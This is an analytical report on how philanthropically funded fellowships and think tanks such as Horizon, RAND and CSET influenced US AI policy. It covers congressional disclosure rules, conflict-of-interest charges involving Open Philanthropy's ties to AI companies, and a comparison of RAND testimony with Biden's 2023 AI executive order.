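In POGO's *Congress* (2016), a letter to House members, POGO and five other groups, among them the National Taxpayers Union, asked the House to require disclosure of fellows' pay. POGO's policy analyst Tim Stretton later took a longer list to the House committee on modernising Congress. Stretton, in *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, recommended that:

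- the House adopt the Senate's disclosure rules;
- both chambers enforce their rules and train offices to follow them;
- the public be able to read the forms online, without a visit to a Senate office building;
- former fellows wait a year before lobbying the office where they served;
- sponsors disclose more about their fellows.

POGO had tried a version of this itself when it ran a congressional fellowship in 2018 and 2019. It published each fellow's stipend and discussed only employment matters with fellows during their placements. Fellows agreed not to work on anything that would benefit POGO, and some had to sell assets or avoid certain work. Stretton reported that none of these requirements was an undue burden.

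The House had not adopted the main proposal when it issued its 2022 manual, which contains no disclosure requirement. The Senate has kept its existing system. Its January 2025 version of form 41.6 still collects only the name and address of the sponsoring organisation, and its June 2026 ethics training still lists educational fellowships as an exception to the ban on private support.

### The Intergovernmental Personnel Act

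Press coverage has often given a different legal basis for AI fellows' work, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, but this is almost certainly wrong for fellows in Congress. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that the act lets nonprofits such as Horizon pay fellows on Capitol Hill. Lazzaro (2023) repeated this in Fortune four days later, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, as did the Washington Examiner in its article on Horizon.

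The Act lets the head of a "Federal agency" borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and other governments. Section 3371 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code defines that term to cover executive agencies, military departments, the federal courts and certain bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. The definition does not mention the House, the Senate, their committees or members' offices.

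There is a little room for doubt because the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal civil service, may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch. But a senator's political staff has little in common with the Library of Congress, and the House and Senate ethics committees base their permission for fellows on their own chambers' rules instead.

The Act can cover a Horizon fellow at the Commerce Department or the Pentagon if the fellow's employer qualifies. A nonprofit qualifies if one of its principal functions is to offer advice, research, education or similar services to governments or to universities concerned with public management. An assignment may last up to two years, and the agency may extend it for up to two more.

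The mistake matters because the Act and the congressional rules rest on nearly opposite ideas. Congress wrote the Act's basic provision for exchanges with state and local governments, in which the work is meant to benefit both sides. The House, by contrast, tells offices not to give fellows work that benefits their sponsor. Anyone who relied on the press accounts would think a statute had approved these placements, but they depend on a conditional exception to an ethics rule.

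### A funder with views but nothing to sell

In 2023, critics saw Horizon's fellows roughly as people who helped write AI bills while being paid by a nonprofit that took no policy positions but got its money from a donor who wanted stricter rules for frontier models. They also doubted that the donor, Open Philanthropy, had no commercial interest in those rules, because it had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, told Politico that it was "misguided" to think the group, its funders or its grantees had financial motives.

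Stretton told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. The wording of the rules gives this view a good deal of support. The House bars "direct or indirect benefit" without limiting it to money, and exempts only the fellow's own learning. A donor who spends millions to get a policy adopted surely benefits, in the ordinary sense, when Congress adopts it.

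Similarly, the House manual bars offices from giving foreign fellows duties that let them influence American policy to their home country's advantage, even if that advantage isn't commercial. The Senate's wording is broader still. It covers any issue related to the funder's interest, whether or not the funder gains anything.

Defenders can reply that the rules target self-dealing. Besides the drug company, the standard example is a defence contractor that offers the Armed Services Committee an employee part-time. The Senate Ethics Committee advises declining such an offer. In both cases the sponsor could make money from the fellow's work. If opinions counted as interests, a health foundation's fellow could not work on health, nor a scientific society's fellow on science. Few programmes could continue under that reading, and Congress has welcomed such fellows for decades. Also, if a safety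 law works, its donors benefit only as members of the public.

They can also point out that Senate offices may accept research and even finished bill text from outside groups, as the ethics committee confirmed in a 1995 ruling. It would be odd if a donor's favourite think tank could give a senator a complete AI bill but a fellow supervised by the senator could not edit it. But a senator knows where a think tank's draft comes from and can discount it accordingly. When a fellow gives advice as part of the staff, the senator may not know who ultimately paid for it.

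Even if a policy view counts as an interest, it is unclear whose view matters. Horizon is the sponsor, and it says it has no positions to advance. If the committee looked past Horizon to its donors, the Senate's test would depend on whether one person or company supplied most of the money. Moskovitz and Tuna's money would probably have met that test in 2022, but Horizon later came to rely on donor-advised funds, so outsiders can no longer apply it.

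Under the same test, the AAAS fellows who joined the Senate in 2023 could apparently work on AI law, because AI companies supplied only about a third of the programme's money and so did not "primarily" fund it. A fellow funded by a single philanthropist might not be able to, even if that philanthropist held no shares in any AI company. Elsewhere in the same guidance, however, the Senate committee states the ban without the word "primarily", and that version could bar both kinds of fellow from that work.

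On balance, the critics interpret the Senate's wording better in the case of Horizon's earliest fellows, if the rule is applied to Horizon's donors rather than to Horizon itself, but the defenders are more accurate about how Congress has used fellowships. In the House, the answer depends on whether winning a policy argument is a "benefit", which the manual does not settle. A cautious office could ask its ethics committee before assigning the work. Some offices may have done so, but the Senate committee keeps its advice confidential, so a fellow could have written clearance to work on AI bills without the public knowing.

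## The 2023–2024 press controversy over funded staff

On 13 October 2023 Politico published a long article by its reporter Brendan Bordelon about the Horizon fellows, which turned a little-known training programme into a political issue. Politico published two more articles by the end of February 2024. That July, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas opened an inquiry into outside-funded AI staff at federal agencies. Some critics thought the fellows were serving the AI companies' interests, while others thought the fellows were trying to hold AI back.

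### Politico's three articles

Politico found more than a dozen fellows funded by Open Philanthropy in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Todd Young of Indiana were then helping Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer lead Congress's work on AI. According to Lazzaro's summary of the article, each of the three had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who had just proposed licences for AI developers, also had a fellow, who had come straight from a job at OpenAI. Others worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

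A list of placements is good evidence that fellows had access, but it does little to show that they had influence. At least one of them probably worked on an AI bill, though, because Open Philanthropy, the funder, had already told applicants to the first class that a congressional fellow's tasks included drafting legislation and educating members.

Bordelon's second article, in December, turned to the AAAS fellows in the Senate, whom five AI companies were partly funding. This was a more direct tie to the industry than Horizon's, which critics had objected to because of its donor's links to AI companies. Stretton, of the watchdog POGO, complained of an AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress to potentially write new laws". The Washington Examiner later used this remark against Horizon, but it fits company-funded fellows much better. According to the donor directory fundsforNGOs,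 Horizon says it accepts no corporate money.

In February 2024, Politico reported that two nonprofits with money from technology billionaires, the Center for AI Policy and the action fund of the Center for AI Safety, had begun lobbying Congress directly about the risk of human extinction. It also reported that many critics saw this as a smokescreen to head off regulation and competition.

The lobbying was cheap. Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying, puts the Center for AI Policy's spending at $483,720 from December 2023 to the spring of 2025, or roughly $360,000 a year. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 190 times that annual figure. Technoskeptic's *Once You See the Big Tech Bias*, an angry rebuttal of the Politico article, puts the ratio at no less than 200 to one and complains that reporters targeted the side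 with almost no money.

Neither ratio is quite fair, because the companies also lobby on taxes, antitrust and much else, and lobbying is a small part of what AI safety donors pay for. By October 2023 Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. By then, Open Philanthropy and its sister organisations were known to have given the Horizon fellowship about $15 million, equal to less than 5 percent of that sum.

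By March the coverage had spread beyond the fellowships. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* (2024) covered the think tank RAND, a State Department-funded report that recommended possible jail terms for unauthorised AI development, and the expected appointment of the safety researcher Paul Christiano to the government's new AI Safety Institute. It described Christiano as someone who sees a "50/50" chance that AI will wipe out humanity. He was joining as a salaried government employee, so the complaint had shifted from who paid people to work on AI policy to what those people believed.

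### Senator Cruz's letters

On 1 July 2024 Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the Departments of Commerce and Transportation, and the National Science Foundation. The committee's announcement, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, presented the inquiry as one into technology companies paying the administration's staff.

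President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave agencies more than 100 tasks on AI. In April 2024 the White House announced that they had finished everything due within 180 days and had hired 150 people for AI work. Cruz asked who else had done the work. In his letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he suggested that agencies had borrowed people under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act while outside groups paid them. He cited Politico's October 2023 article for the concern that such people serve their funders. The Act was the relevant law here because these were executive agencies.

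The argument has a gap. Cruz himself listed four ways an agency could have met the deadlines: hiring people, pausing other projects, giving existing staff more work, or borrowing outsiders. The low hiring figure is evidence against only the first. Giving existing staff more work is the most ordinary of the other three, and Cruz asked about it in his questions.

Cruz also treated Moskovitz as representing "large AI technology companies", although Moskovitz had left Facebook in 2008 and was now paying for work by people who mostly wanted tighter rules on such companies. The letters missed most of the fellows in dispute. Cruz relied on a New York Post article that had placed Moskovitz's fellows at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department, but of these only the Commerce Department received a letter. The inquiry did not cover fellows in Congress, although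 Politico had found at least one at Cruz's own committee.

The request for records was still reasonable. Cruz asked for each borrowed person's title, office and AI work, and a copy of the written agreement. The National Science Foundation had requested money to help support 1,630 positions under the Act without telling Congress which organisations the people came from. The personnel office that oversees the Act could not have helped much. As Axios pointed out in *Scoop*, the Government Accountability Office found in 2022 that the office did not know how often agencies used the Act.

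Cruz set a deadline of 15 July for replies. The science foundation had not answered an earlier informal enquiry from the committee's staff, and neither the committee nor the agencies appear to have published any replies to the letters. Axios had predicted that a Republican win in the Senate could turn the letters into a lengthy investigation. Republicans won, and Cruz became the committee's chairman in January 2025. But President Trump revoked Biden's order that same month, which removed the main reason for the letters.

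### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

The most serious conflict-of-interest charge was that the fellows were advising senators on rules for AI companies while depending on a donor who stood to gain financially if certain AI companies did well. Open Philanthropy's links to OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were unusually close for a grantmaker that wanted government to regulate both companies. But the links differed a good deal in how much money anyone could make from them.

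| Tie | What it could be worth |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's $30 million commitment to OpenAI, 2017 | No financial return, since this was a gift to what was then purely a nonprofit. It did bring influence: Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board until 2021. |
| Sam Altman's investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, 2016 | It gave OpenAI's future chief executive a stake in Moskovitz's business, and gave Moskovitz no stake in OpenAI. |
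| Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, 2021 | A direct financial interest, which Moskovitz still held when the first fellows started work. |
| Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president | A large financial interest for the household of a senior person at the grantmaker. |

So the links to OpenAI, which received most of the attention in 2023, were financially weaker than the links to Anthropic. The Anthropic links were a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, whatever anyone's motives were. Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, denied any financial motive. Sceptics don't have to rely on that denial alone, because the rules most safety groups wanted would have put costs on Anthropic too. Whether those rules would have cost its competitors more is discussed below, with the charge about large firms.

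Some fellows had their own links to the companies. Asked about the "revolving door", Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that people who have worked at a big AI company don't necessarily support it, and that some come away quite critical. That is true of a number of well-known former employees. But fellows might also join companies after the fellowship. In its call for the second class of fellows, Open Philanthropy (2022) mentioned AI governance work at technology companies as a possible next step, and expected fellows' knowledge of policymaking to be useful there.

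The charge also concerns how the programme chose its fellows. Levine told Politico that Horizon was separate from Open Philanthropy and that the foundation had no say in how Horizon screened, trained or placed people.

The recruitment texts fit awkwardly with this reply. The application form for the first class, which Open Philanthropy later posted, asked applicants to explain how their plans fitted the foundation's aims for technology's effects on society. In a public question session in 2021, Open Philanthropy's *AMA*, someone asked how the programme differed from TechCongress and AAAS. The foundation answered that fellows would have much the same experience, but that it was "particularly excited" to support people who shared its focus on the long-term implications of a few technologies, especially AI and biotechnology. The 2022 call went further, listing "sufficient alignment with Open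 Phil's priorities in AI, biosecurity, and other global risks" first among the three qualities selectors would mainly look for.

The fellows Politico wrote about in October 2023 were almost certainly selected under one of these texts, since the third class had not yet started. Zwetsloot has said he ran the project independently, and Levine's denial may be accurate too. But a funder that sets the selection criterion can influence who is chosen without picking the fellows itself. Zwetsloot's team could have chosen every fellow without consulting the foundation and still, by applying the published criterion, have selected people who shared its concerns.

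How much this matters depends on what "priorities" meant. Someone can think that AI might cause a catastrophe and still oppose licences, export controls or any particular bill, and applicants weren't asked in the texts to support any such measure. But the form included a short essay question about one policy idea that the government should pursue, and selectors would have learned a good deal about an applicant's views from the answer.

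Horizon now says that it does not screen applicants for ideological alignment. The Washington Examiner, which is critical of the programme, found that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against burdensome regulation. This is decent evidence that fellows' views varied in the later classes. The critics were right that the programme preferred people who shared its donor's worries for the first two classes. They had much less evidence for the further claim that fellows shaped policy to suit OpenAI or Anthropic.

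### How much the public could see

Lazzaro described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence", and the New York Post accused effective altruists in a headline of "secretly placing followers" in the White House. These descriptions are mostly wrong about the fellowship. Open Philanthropy advertised the programme and answered applicants' questions on a public forum. Its website named all 15 fellows in the first class, with their backgrounds and host organisations, and a public grant record lists the cost to the nearest ten dollars.

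A better version of the complaint is that all this disclosure was voluntary and appeared where the people affected were unlikely to look. A company lobbyist or a civil rights group that met a senator's AI adviser had no particular reason to check a foundation's website first. Congress's own records would have added little, since at best they list the sponsoring organisation.

Voluntary disclosure also became less informative as Horizon grew. In late 2023 The Chronicle of Philanthropy could name two other supporters, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. But much of the later money came through donor-advised funds, and tax filings can include little detail about a grant. Grantable's profile of Horizon's funding lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust in 2024 with a one-word purpose, "HEALTH", which might refer to Horizon's work on biosecurity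 or might just be a clerical category. A much smaller gift of $104,741 from Giving What We Can, a charity that two founders of effective altruism set up, has a full and accurate sentence about moving AI and biotechnology experts into policy.

Until Horizon names its large donors, outsiders can't judge how well it applies its rule against donors who want a particular policy outcome. Horizon could fix this by asking its large donors for permission to name them.

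### Bias, privacy and other present harms

Politico's article placed the fellows in a network whose focus on long-term risk, critics feared, would "divert Congress from more immediate rules that would tie the hands" of technology firms. A senator has a few hours a week for AI at most. If the office's only technical adviser is worried about engineered viruses, the senator may spend those hours on that threat rather than on software that wrongly rejects job applicants or companies that sell location data. On this view, technology firms benefit even if the adviser dislikes them, because rules on bias and privacy would bind products they already sell, while rules about future models mostly would not.

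Zwetsloot replied that Horizon leaves the agenda to fellows and their hosts, and cited fellows working on audits of AI tools for equity and on technology infrastructure in Africa. Open Philanthropy likewise told congressional applicants on its first recruitment page that they should be happy with a fairly broad range of subjects, though the same organisation was choosing people for their interest in long-term risks. These are fair points, but a few examples can't establish what most fellows did.

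Some evidence for the charge comes from the Senate's leadership. The Daily Beast reported that Schumer opened a forum on AI in December 2023 with a speech about doom and pressed the guests for their "P(Doom)", their estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. But that was one of nine such forums that autumn, and others dealt with elections, jobs, copyright and privacy, so if the fellows were trying to keep those subjects off Schumer's list, they failed.

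Privacy is also a poor example for the critics because Congress had failed to pass a general privacy law for many years before anyone from Horizon arrived. The most promising bill in a long time passed its House committee by a wide margin in July 2022 but never reached a floor vote. Only two of Open Philanthropy's first 15 fellows had gone to Congress that year. Disputes over whether federal law should override state privacy laws and whether individuals should be able to sue explain the failure much better.

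Cruz's letters are evidence against this charge. Besides Moskovitz, they named Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who had helped to fund the placement of associates in the White House science office. Cruz disliked that office's "aggressive agenda" on "algorithmic discrimination", the same problem that Politico's critics thought outside money was pushing aside. Wealthy donors were evidently paying for work on both kinds of harm, and people who objected to the funding for one tended to overlook the funding for the other.

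Crowding out may still have happened within a single office, where one adviser's interests can matter a lot and the office's own staff may be tempted to spend their time on whatever the free specialist knows about. A fair test would compare offices' work on bias and privacy before and after a fellow arrived, and check whether that work fell or only grew more slowly than their work on catastrophic risk.

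### Licences and large firms

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made the fourth charge most clearly. Raji told Politico that Open Philanthropy's network wanted licences for AI developers because only a few companies could get them, and that a licensing system "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". OpenAI and Anthropic would be among the companies most likely to get a licence.

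The economic argument is sound, though limited. Suppose a licence costs $5 million a year in tests, paperwork and lawyers. That is half a percent of the budget for a company that spends $1 billion a year on its models, but a quarter for a start-up that spends $20 million. If every developer needs a licence, the large company gains from the rule even while it complains about the cost. Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, and chief executives don't usually ask for rules that would hurt their companies.

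However, a duty that applies only above a compute threshold costs a start-up nothing until it trains a model on the scale of the largest ones, and by then it is no longer small. Biden's executive order, which Cruz accused of protecting established AI companies, required reports on most models only if their training used more than 10^26 operations. A company with $20 million could not have afforded to train such a model in 2023. A growing company that crosses the threshold still faces a new cost that its larger competitors have already absorbed, and a legislature could later lower the threshold.

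Licensing also helps Raji's case in a way the milder proposals do not, because a regulator that can refuse permission has to decide whom to trust, and it will probably find it easier to trust companies whose staff it already knows. A duty to publish a safety framework does not require that choice. But a regulator could also refuse permission to the leading companies, and people who fear catastrophe want licences mainly so that a government can stop those companies from releasing a dangerous model.

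Politico's critics were therefore right to worry about licences, but had a weaker case against AI safety rules in general. It is harder to judge donors' motives from the proposals alone. A donor who thinks that frontier models might be catastrophic will want strict rules for the few companies able to build them, and a donor who wants to shelter those companies from competition might ask for the same rules. The companies' behaviour once a bill is close to passing is better evidence, but they never had to reveal their real position on Blumenthal's plan, because Congress did not pass it.

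### The charges after 2024

The controversy did Horizon little visible harm. Offices in both parties kept taking its fellows, and its 2026 class was its largest so far. Congress did not change its disclosure rules.

Moskovitz in effect responded to the charge about money by transferring an Anthropic stake to charitable ownership in 2025. Any later growth in the stake's value would fund grants rather than make Moskovitz richer. This answers the simplest version of the conflict-of-interest charge, that a billionaire was paying for regulation to increase a personal fortune.

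In 2025 the Washington Examiner revived the charges over Senator Banks's chip bill, and this time the suspicion was that Horizon's fellows had helped to restrict the industry. By September 2026 senior Trump officials were attacking effective altruism by name. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that its research chief, Emil Michael, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". They interpret the campaign as an attempt to discredit worries about AI before they are written into law. If so, it had not worked by then, since a Politico poll they cite found that 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

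Other critics returned to the question of funding that month. Crozier (2026) wrote in the Washington Examiner that allies of Anthropic were backing "independent" organisations that warn about AI. Bass (2026), in a broadly worded social media post calling for a congressional investigation, argued that the 2025 transfer had made the problem worse. According to Bass, the stake went to Good Ventures, was worth about $500 million in early 2025, and had passed $7.7 billion about sixteen months later, when it made up most of the foundation's portfolio.

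Those figures come from one hostile critic and are unconfirmed. Some claims Bass based on them are clearly overstated. For example, Bass wrote that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is "on Anthropic's payroll", although by Bass's own account the money comes from foundations.

The underlying point still deserves an answer. If the figures are roughly right, one holding of Anthropic stock is worth nearly twice the $4 billion that Open Philanthropy had helped to give away by the time it changed its name. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, makes the related point, without the accusations, that the next wave of money for AI safety, potentially $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies selling shares to the public. A foundation in this position has a financial interest in an AI company's success even if nobody connected with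 it can profit personally. Every fellowship and think tank that hopes for its grants shares that interest less directly. The foundation could reduce its interest by selling the shares and spreading the proceeds across other investments. In 2023 Levine could answer the critics by talking about motives, but a foundation with most of its assets in Anthropic would also have to explain its portfolio.

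## How think tanks turned research into government text

Open Philanthropy spent far more on think tanks than on fellowships. Between 2019 and 2021 it committed over $90 million to CSET, a Georgetown think tank, about six times the known spending on the Horizon fellowship by late 2023. Think tanks also seem to have come closer than fellows to writing official AI policy. The best-documented case involves President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that has worked for the federal government for 75 years.

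### Papers, testimony, drafts and loans

Published papers are the slowest way to influence government text and the easiest for outsiders to follow. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a RAND study by Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), asked 24 American experts which measures would best reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. A congressional office can take promising options from such a study, but someone still has to turn them into a rule with definitions and numbers.

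Testimony is more selective, because a committee has to invite the witness. It gives a researcher a few minutes with legislators and puts specific recommendations on the public record. Much of the content comes from earlier papers. Dewey Murdick, then CSET's executive director, told senators in *Written testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick* (2023) that many of its ideas drew on CSET's analysis.

Researchers also send drafts privately to congressional staff and White House officials, who sometimes ask for them. Unlike most papers and testimony, these drafts can contain exact wording.

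An institute can also lend a researcher to the government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The researcher then works on policy from inside and can read drafts that outside advisers don't see.

### The grants to CSET and RAND

CSET began with a grant of $55 million over five years, which Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* dates to January 2019. Press accounts usually put the next large grant at $42 million, as The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, reported at the time. The funder's own record, Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*, lists $38.92 million over three years. Neither source explains the difference.

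Murdick, CSET's director, told The Hoya that the first grant was "basically a risk" and the later one a validation of the centre's "positive policy outcomes and impacts". So he thought the donor was paying for an effect on policy, at least in a general sense. CSET also told Politico that it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations. Both statements can be true, since a donor who likes a centre's recommendations doesn't need to dictate them.

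The RAND figures are more confusing, because different writers added up different gifts.

| Gift to RAND in 2023 | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April | $5.5 million | a technology policy training programme and a research fund |
| May, by Politico's dating | $10 million in tax filings, $14 million in the funder's later record | biosecurity |
| October | $10.5 million | training, RAND's graduate school, a China research centre and a research fund |
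| Undated | $666,667 | general support |

The amounts in tax filings, taken from Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, total about $26.7 million. In October 2023, Politico reported more than $15 million, which is the April gift plus the biosecurity gift. Senator Cruz later wrote of $16 million, which is almost certainly the April gift plus the October gift. The two sums share only the April gift of $5.5 million. The biosecurity gift may have grown after 2023, since Open Philanthropy gave the higher figure in a 2024 record.

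Open Philanthropy let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend the three large gifts. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* explains that the funder had been impressed by Matheny's earlier work, which included founding CSET and serving in the Biden White House. Matheny also sat on Horizon's board and in September 2023 joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-member body that helps oversee Anthropic. RAND said it had reviewed his seat on the trust for conflicts of interest and that he had no financial interest in Anthropic.

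RAND probably depended on this donor much less than CSET did, because it also runs four research centres for the federal government. But the gifts were large relative to RAND's work on AI. Good Ventures gave RAND $39.3 million across 2023 and 2024, according to Grantable, and Open Philanthropy recorded a later gift of $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Jeff Alstott, the centre's director in 2024, had by then become the central figure in the controversy over the executive order.

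### Alstott's licensing proposal

Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House. On 19 April 2023 he emailed a detailed plan for licensing AI developers to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up. He wanted Congress to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems. He wrote that about 40 congressional staffers from both parties had already received the proposal.

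Politico obtained the email for its article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. In the email, Alstott said the proposal was "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday confirmed the email's contents and said Alstott wanted the document kept private because it was not final. Hiday also said that Open Philanthropy's gifts, the first of which arrived that month, had no bearing on RAND's recommendations.

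Sending staffers an unfinished draft is normal, and the staffers knew who had sent this one. But sending it to 40 people in both parties looks more like persuasion, or a search for an ally, than the subsidy Hall and Deardorff's theory describes.

RAND's defence is weakest on the status of the document. RAND's authority comes partly from its procedures for published research, which include quality review and disclosure of funding. A proposal that is "not a RAND report" goes through neither, yet a staffer who gets one from a senior RAND scientist will probably give it some of the same trust. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Politico that Congress might adopt policies without knowing about such conflicts of interest, because "it's all kind of hidden". He had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, so academics worried about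 bias and privacy also had ways to get their ideas into government text.

Licensing had other prominent supporters in 2023. Matheny recommended it to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post. So did Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, whose work Open Philanthropy had funded in 2020. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley put licences into their framework for AI legislation that September. But OpenAI's chief executive had already asked the Senate for licensing in May, so the framework is poor evidence that Alstott's draft had any effect.

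### Six recommendations to the Senate

Alstott made a version of the case publicly on 19 September 2023, before a subcommittee of the Senate's homeland security committee. The other witnesses were Murdick of CSET and Gregory Allen of the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies (U.S. Senate, 2023). Two of the three witnesses worked for institutions with large grants from Open Philanthropy. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

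The written version, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), argues that the government needs to see every stage of AI development, from the computing hardware through training to release. Release matters most for models that a developer publishes in full, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Alstott made six recommendations, four about AI and two about gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order. The most demanding was an independent assessment of frontier models, after which regulators could hold back a model that failed. He compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches.

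The testimony says that it gives Alstott's own opinions and is not a research publication. It does not mention Open Philanthropy.

### RAND's part in the executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, six weeks after the hearing. That December, Politico reported in *Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order* that RAND had helped write the order. Cruz relied on the article in a letter to Matheny of 13 September 2024, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. He summarized it as saying that RAND's senior information scientist (Alstott's title) and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which deals with safety and security.

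RAND has described its role more modestly. Cruz wrote that a few days before Biden signed the order, Matheny acknowledged that RAND had helped with the drafting, and that a spokesperson later described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions. In September 2025, RAND told Fox News (*Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*) that Matheny personally had "no role" in crafting the order and that its researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked for it.

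These accounts conflict less than they seem to. RAND's researchers could have sent long drafts at the White House's request while Matheny himself wrote nothing, and an initial recommendation can be written as finished text. It is still unknown how much of RAND's wording survived review by the White House and the agencies, and only the drafts would show this.

Cruz asked for those drafts, among much else. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) lists the five requests. Cruz wanted:

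- a detailed account of RAND's role in the order;
- the names of RAND staff who had worked with or for the federal government;
- every federal grant or contract since January 2021 on AI or misinformation;
- a list of meetings with federal employees between June and November 2023;
- all documents and research that RAND had given the government since January 2021.

The deadline was 27 September 2024, and RAND does not appear to have published an answer.

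The letter mixes a serious question with weaker claims. Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic. He also presented the order as a plan for censorship and pointed to RAND's earlier government contracts on misinformation. A worried reader could see a threat to speech in Section 4, which asks companies to report tests of whether a model could help "influence real or virtual events" and calls for guidance on labelling synthetic content. Alstott's six recommendations are an unlikely source of any such threat, because none of them mentions speech or misinformation.

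### Comparing the testimony with the order

Cruz's most specific claim was that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations. Both texts are public, and the table compares the testimony with section 4 of the order as printed in the Federal Register (2023).

| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 of the order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with over 10,000 advanced chips must report them, secure them and check who runs very large computations on them | Owners must report clusters above 10^20 operations per second. Commerce must propose rules for cloud providers to report foreign customers' large training runs. Clusters have no duty to be secure, and American customers face no checks | Partly adopted |
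| Developers must protect models from theft or leaks, perhaps above 10^26 training operations | Developers must tell the government how they protect models above 10^26 operations | Same threshold, weaker duty |
| Independent assessors examine frontier models before, during and after training, and regulators could hold back unsafe ones | Developers must report the results of safety tests. No independent assessor, and no power to hold a model back | Mostly missing |
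| A safe harbour lets companies and agencies share safety problems | No safe harbour | Missing |
| Gene synthesis companies and makers of synthesis machines must know their customers | A framework encourages suppliers to screen customers, and funding agencies must make researchers buy from suppliers that follow it | Similar aim, through funding |
| Suppliers must screen genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | The same framework covers the screening of sequences, with standards and stress tests but no set length | Similar aim, through funding |

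Section 4 of the order covers five of the six subjects in Alstott's recommendations but adopts none of the recommendations in full. Cruz was wrong about what the order required, though he was nearly right about which subjects it covered.

A leading AI chip in 2023 could perform very roughly 10^15 operations per second, so the order's reporting threshold of 10^20 for clusters meant something like 100,000 chips, ten times Alstott's figure. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster that size would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about twelve days. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need about four months at the same unrealistic efficiency. Under the order's higher threshold, its owner could host a frontier training run without reporting the cluster, although the model's developer would still have to report the model.

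The 10^26 figure appears in both the testimony and the order. This is the best textual evidence of RAND's influence, or of a common source, but it doesn't show who had the number first. The White House presumably had a draft by mid-September, so Alstott may have been publicly recommending provisions he had already helped write in private. The order also sets a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and the testimony has no equivalent.

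The order omits almost everything in the testimony that would have let someone stop a company. This is probably partly because a president can direct federal agencies but needs a statute to impose duties on companies. The order's reporting requirements relied on the Defense Production Act, a law about securing supplies for national defence. A licensing system, or a regulator that could hold back a model, would almost certainly have needed a new act of Congress.

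If Politico's account is right, RAND's researchers had an unusually direct part in writing national AI policy, but they did not get the measure Alstott had been promoting since April. Critics who feared a licensing system that would protect OpenAI and Anthropic had less reason to worry about this order than about the proposal in Alstott's email.

### What the repeal removed, and what came back

Because the executive order was not legislation, a later president could revoke it. RAND researchers warned of this in an April 2024 paper, which Cruz quoted in his letter, and urged Congress to consider something more permanent.

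President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A second Trump order, printed in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, required his advisers to review all policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under Biden's order. The duties to report large models and computing clusters lost their legal basis after less than fifteen months. Guidance that agencies had already published did not disappear immediately, but it no longer had presidential support.

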